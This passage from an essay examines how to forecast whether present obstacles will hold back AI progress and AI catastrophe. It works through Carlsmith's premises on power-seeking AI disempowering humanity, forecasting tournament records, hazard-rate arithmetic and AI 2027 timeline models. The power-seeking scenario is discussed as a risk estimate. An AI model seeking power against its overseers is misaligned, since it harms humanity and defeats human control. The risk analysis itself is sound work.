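| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
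| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. Practical friction matters most for the fifth premise. Carlsmith noted that a power-seeking system would need computing power, money, secrecy, and either automated factories or human helpers, and that people would be trying to stop it.

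He anticipated most of Yudkowsky's complaints. He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises coming true, and that each added premise tends to lower the estimate. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to the original version by then. He also said the result was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, which he would have added a percentage point or two to cover. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

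In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but raising the first five by no more than ten points each, to 75%, 85%, 50%, 75% and 45%, takes the product to 10.2%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in the "double-digit" range. That statement gives no date by which this would happen and doesn't go through the six premises, so it isn't strictly an update of the earlier estimate.

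Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was 5%, and he doubled it a year later. The change shows that a product of six guesses is weak grounds for either comfort or alarm. It doesn't prove that the first estimate committed the fallacy, since Carlsmith may have learned something in between.

Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, objected that it treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, when survival might be the one that does. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has a 90% chance of going right given that the earlier ones did, the chance of survival is 53%. Both ways of dividing the question are legitimate and should give the same answer, so if a forecaster tries both and the answers are very different, some of the conditional probabilities are wrong.

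### A step that every route needs

The same arithmetic supports the best argument for defenders of friction, which is that one independent obstacle matters more than several that would fall together. The chance that all five obstacles with a common cause fall is 14.8%. Adding a sixth of the same kind lowers it only to 13.3%, but adding one that also has a 30% chance of falling, and that the general advance doesn't affect, lowers it to 4.4%.

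A shared obstacle matters even more when there are several routes. Suppose the four routes with a 10% chance each also share one necessary step, which has an independent 10% chance of becoming possible. The chance of harm drops from 34% to 3.4%. It can't rise above 10%, however many more routes anyone thinks of, as long as they all need that step, so the defender no longer has to answer each new scenario separately.

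Nuclear weapons come close to this pattern, because every design needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Laboratory work may be a similar obstacle for biological weapons, since someone has to handle living material whether a person or an AI wrote the instructions.

Necessity and independence are both hard conditions to meet. A step is necessary only if there is no way around it, including paying someone else to do it. It is independent only if the advance that removes the other obstacles does not affect it. Work done on a computer will usually not be independent in this sense, while slow physical work is more likely to be.

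Relying on a single step also has the drawback that Amdahl's law describes. All the routes can get easier while the overall risk hardly changes, because that step still limits them. If it then stops being an obstacle, the chance of harm in the example rises at once from 3.4% to 34%.

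## How forecasters should discount present obstacles

Estimating the probability that an obstacle will be overcome by a certain date is harder than combining such probabilities. The record of earlier forecasts is a good place to start. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly obstacles in AI would be overcome, but some of the same people greatly overestimated how quickly factories, prices and public attitudes would change.

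### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months answering forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. The format rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

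| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. Their four errors are not independent, because one general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. A forecaster who misjudged that improvement would therefore get all four wrong.

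Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule, which applies the persistence premise mechanically, did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that move slowly, but it would have done terribly on the AI questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. A forecaster therefore needs a specific reason to depart from a trend in either direction.

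Longer forecasts are harder to score, but surveys show how unstable they are. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The survey asked most of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. Yudkowsky's essay gives the figures as 44 and 121. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

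The gap remained when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They got 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and do not know why the dates are so far apart. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for four particular jobs and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made the whole process seem longer. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, although the question asked only when automation would be feasible.

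The answers also depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and for tasks their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave a probability for each of three years, and their answers put it 34 years away. The combined date had also moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A date that depends this much on wording, format and the past year's news isn't a good reason for much reassurance or alarm.

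The 2016 respondents also judged their own job the most secure of the four. They expected machines to match truck drivers in 10 to 13 years and surgeons in 31 to 46, depending on where the respondent had studied, but AI researchers only in 80 to 124. When researchers in 2023 named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. These answers fit Yudkowsky's claim that people at the frontier overrate the difficulty of their work. The 2016 forecast for AI researchers now looks too slow, since METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic ten years later.

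Mathematics produced the largest surprises. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. When its top level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). AI could hardly solve such problems in July 2025, but that was a poor basis for predicting what it would do over the following year.

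People who followed the trend did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's predictions with results at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath's main problem set was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, with a forecast of 1.1 and a result of 1.13. They were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Some had relied on another argument from friction, which failed. They reasoned that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because of the scrutiny that would follow.

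### Forecasts that ignored friction

The tournament also included questions about clean energy, on which the forecasters were much too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

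The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and clean energy. This optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean energy, so we can't conclude from either result that the more accurate group judges obstacles well.

Nuclear power is an older example. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The forecasters expected the cost to fall with experience, as it does for many technologies, but it rose. The promises about driverless cars and Hinton's advice about radiologists are similar examples.

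Forecasts about AI and society have gone wrong in this way too. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a self-assessment of the *AI 2027* scenario, finds that events have moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed the scenario described. One of the scenario's wrong predictions was that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a high priority.

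In most of these cases somebody had to build a plant, get permission or change many people's minds. The forecasts that overrated obstacles were mostly about how well a model would do on a test, which a laboratory can improve without asking anyone. This suggests that forecasters should discount present difficulty heavily when the work happens on a computer, and little or not at all when it needs construction or consent. One exception is revenue, which depends on customers choosing to pay. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error, but Epoch AI thinks most of it came from revenue growing faster than anyone extrapolated.

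### Six steps

A forecaster can turn this into a routine:

1. **Name the obstacle and the date.** "AI is bad at biology" cannot be wrong on any particular day. "A beginner using the best public model will fail to assemble DNA in a laboratory in 2028" can.
2. **Decide whether it is friction or a hard barrier, and for whom.** It helps to ask who maintains the obstacle and who would profit from removing it.
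3. **Find a rate of decline or a reference class.** If the cost of overcoming the obstacle has a history, estimate how fast it halves. If the obstacle has simply stood there, find out how long people have seriously tried to remove it, or how often similar obstacles have fallen.
4. **Look for substitute routes and common causes.** Either can outweigh the answer to the third step.
5. **State the probability that it will still stand on the date.** Then ask the question the other way, by naming the year in which that probability falls to 50%. If the two answers disagree, as they did in the survey of AI researchers, neither is ready to use.
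6. **Name an observation that would change the number.** It should be something that could happen within a year or so, because a forecast that nobody can check before 2040 will not improve before then.

Most friction arguments in public debate leave out the first and last steps. Those steps take a few minutes and need no mathematics, and doing them often shows that the two sides were talking about different years. The third step takes the most work, and the right method depends on whether the obstacle weakens gradually or disappears all at once.

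### Obstacles that fall all at once

Some obstacles consist of a missing idea. They do not get visibly weaker, because until someone has the idea there is nothing to see. The commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 came up was describing an obstacle of this kind. The chance that such an obstacle falls in a given year, if it has stood until then, is its hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it falls within t years is

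1 − (1 − h)^t.

The die has a hazard rate of 5% per roll. If each roll stands for a year, the chance of a 1 within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Hazard rate | Falls within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If an obstacle disappears suddenly, without weakening first, a person who checks it every January will correctly report that it is as solid as ever, right up to the year it disappears. The absence of any sign of weakening is therefore almost no help in predicting when it will go. If the obstacle has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, it is also reasonable to say each year that its end is probably far off, but a forecaster who says so has a 40% chance of being proved wrong within a decade.

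The hard part is choosing h. A crude but useful answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If people have tried seriously for n years and failed every time, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that they succeed in the next year, and a chance of

m / (n + m + 1)

that they succeed within m years. After 20 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/31, or 32%. After only two years of failure it is 10/13, or 77%. The rule starts by treating every hazard rate as equally likely, which is too generous to some goals, such as perpetual motion. It does capture how much more reassuring a long failed effort is than a short one.

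The rule also assumes that the amount of effort stays the same each year. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood for about 27 years at the start of 2026, so the rule gave it a 3% chance of being disproved that year. But only a small number of people had worked on it in those years, and in 2026 AI systems joined them. If a hazard rate starts at 5% and increasing effort raises it by 30% each year, the chance that the obstacle is overcome within ten years is 93%, compared with 40% if the rate stays at 5%. Forecasters who use a historical hazard rate for an intellectual problem should therefore say whether they expect effort to stay at its historical level.

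### How far cost forecasts miss

Obstacles that wear down gradually are easier to forecast, but people who fit a halving time tend to treat the resulting date as more exact than it is. Farmer and Lafond measured how inexact such forecasts are. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. For each one, they forecast costs from past dates by extending the average rate of decline over the previous five years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

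In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. A forecaster who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error that grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first part of the expression comes from future shocks, and the second from imperfect measurement of the past trend. With ten years of data, the expression is 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 60 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of the expression, so it is nearly three times as large at twenty years. The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next.

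Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar panels, which had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. They gave a probability of only about 5% that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, but they were much less certain how far the price would fall. Their figures imply a median price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, down from 82 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to somewhat over a dollar. They also found that technologies that improve faster have bigger shocks, so it may be hardest to predict when the fastest-shrinking obstacles will disappear.

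The 13 technologies left out of the study, including nuclear electricity, had no clear downward trend in cost. The results therefore show how far off a forecast will be when a cost is already known to be falling. A forecaster can't use them to tell whether a new obstacle will shrink, as the cost of solar panels did, or persist, as the cost of nuclear power did.

Using several forecasting methods may do little to narrow the range, because the methods can err together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts from Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. The two nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. The same caution applies to the 2026 update on *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one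 of its authors, was struck that three ways of predicting when AI will take over coding had "independently" given him basically the same answer. They were based on the length of tasks that models can do, the speed-up models give programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. All three measures have been rising over the same few years, and one person chose the settings for all three methods.

### Adding up the gaps

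Without a cost history or a long record of attempts, a forecaster can list what is still missing and estimate how long each item will take. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this method, which it called "benchmarks and gaps", to estimate for *AI 2027* when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, and is cheap and fast enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer, each working 30 times as fast.

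They started from the date when AI would reach about the level of the best human on RE-Bench, then listed the ways real work is harder than the test. For each gap, they estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close. The table gives Lifland's median and 80% range for each gap, with the median from forecasters at FutureSearch for comparison.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
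|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 14.7 |

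A simulation drew a value for each gap, added them up, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. It made the gaps tend to be long or short together, which is a sensible way to handle shared causes. Lifland's median date was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. FutureSearch's median was 2032.

Adding up the medians in such a table underestimates the total delay. A gap with a median of 3 months and a range from 0.5 to 18 has an average of about 8 months, because the long delays are much further from the median than the short ones. The simulation avoids this error.

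titotal, the physicist who reviewed diamond nanobots, wrote the most detailed criticism. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the report shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but that the simulation never uses it. Each forecaster simply typed in a range for the date when AI would reach the target. The curve itself depended on an assumed maximum score well above the best human's, and when titotal let the data choose the maximum, the curve had already almost levelled off. The gap sizes were guesses about a technology that did not exist yet, so nobody could test them. titotal also drew six curves that could each claim to fit the existing data on task length. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

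Another objection, in *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people are bad at knowing what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier tests were more obviously far from the real goal, though it admitted that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The row for things nobody had thought of is meant to allow for this, and the forecasters' figures for it differ by a factor of nearly three. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, about the FutureSearch forecasts, adds that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Both teams set their final dates later than the dates from their models to allow for what the models left out.

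The method's history supports the critics on precision. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, and the median moved to March 2030. The team later found a coding mistake that had made the original date about nine months too early. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model and made the team's median for full coding automation three to five years later. The team said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

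Events up to mid-2026 have supported the scenario more than the model behind it. Progress has run at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, which is closer than most AI forecasts get, even allowing for the authors grading their own forecast. The list of gaps is also useful to someone who rejects all its numbers. A sceptic who thinks AI will not replace engineers soon can say which gap will hold it up, and both sides can then track progress on that gap.

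### A claim from start to finish

One claim is that AI research can't accelerate beyond our control soon because people still have to do much of the coding. The 2026 update on *AI 2027* gives enough numbers to work through this claim.

The first step is to make the claim specific. The update forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The claim is then that no such system will exist at the end of 2028, about 30 months after the update's mid-2026 estimates.

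The second step is easy because this obstacle is friction. No law of nature prevents machines from programming, many rich companies would profit from automating it, and nobody is trying to stop them, except perhaps through regulation.

For the third step, Kokotajlo treats the speed-up that AI gives to coding as the quantity to track. If AI makes engineers u times as fast, he assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals of d months. When it takes a speed-up of U to qualify as an automated coder, the wait is

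d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

His median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed-up | 2 times | 4 times: 13 months | 1.04 times: 44 months |
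| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months: 15 months | 10 months: 42 months |
| Speed-up required | 20 times | 10 times: 16 months | 32 times: 25 months |

The range for the present speed-up comes from conflicting estimates. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from the same employee surveys, and the slower doubling time is twice Kokotajlo's estimate. The required speed-up matters least because the formula takes its logarithm.

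The most uncertain number here is how much help engineers are already getting, which nobody knows to within a factor of three. This is odd, because people who argue from friction usually treat present difficulty as more certain than the future. Cotra's guess of a tenfold gain is for researchers' labour rather than coding speed, but a tenfold coding speed-up would leave a wait of only five months.

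All these figures assume that the trend continues to the end, but by Amdahl's law it may not. A 20-fold speed-up is impossible while more than 5% of the work stays at its old pace. The update's full model avoids this limit by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, since its authors consider it unrealistic that some important ones would always need people. Even if they are right, AI might not reach that point until after 2028.

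The fourth step also weakens the claim, because progress can accelerate while engineers are still essential. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has already roughly doubled. So the reassurance could be wrong even if the engineers are all still needed at the end of 2028. A general improvement in models would also help with choosing experiments and interpreting results, the next obstacles a defender of the claim would mention.

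For the fifth step, let q be the chance that the last 5% of the work holds out past 2028, and r the chance that the trend is too slow to get there even if it doesn't. The chance that the obstacle still stands is

q + (1 − q) × r.

Most of the waits in the table are shorter than 30 months, so 25% is a fair value for r. The 40% value for q is a guess, because there is little evidence about it. Together they give 55%. Varying q from 20% to 60% changes the answer from 40% to 70%, while varying r from 10% to 40% changes it only from 46% to 64%. The answer depends most on whether the last few tasks prove hard, which none of the trend data measures.

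One of the update's authors lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% seemed too confident. His estimate is compatible with a 45% chance of one by the end of 2028. He assumes that development goes as fast as technically possible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down should think the obstacle more likely to last.

The last step is to state what evidence would change the estimate. Under Kokotajlo's central values, AI will make engineers about six times as fast by the middle of 2027. If a careful trial inside a laboratory then finds that it makes them at most twice as fast, the obstacle deserves much more credit than 55%. A better test of q would be to list the coding tasks that engineers at one company still do by hand now, and check the list every few months. If the same tasks stay on the list while the rest of the work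 gets faster, the defender of the claim has identified the part of the work that matters.
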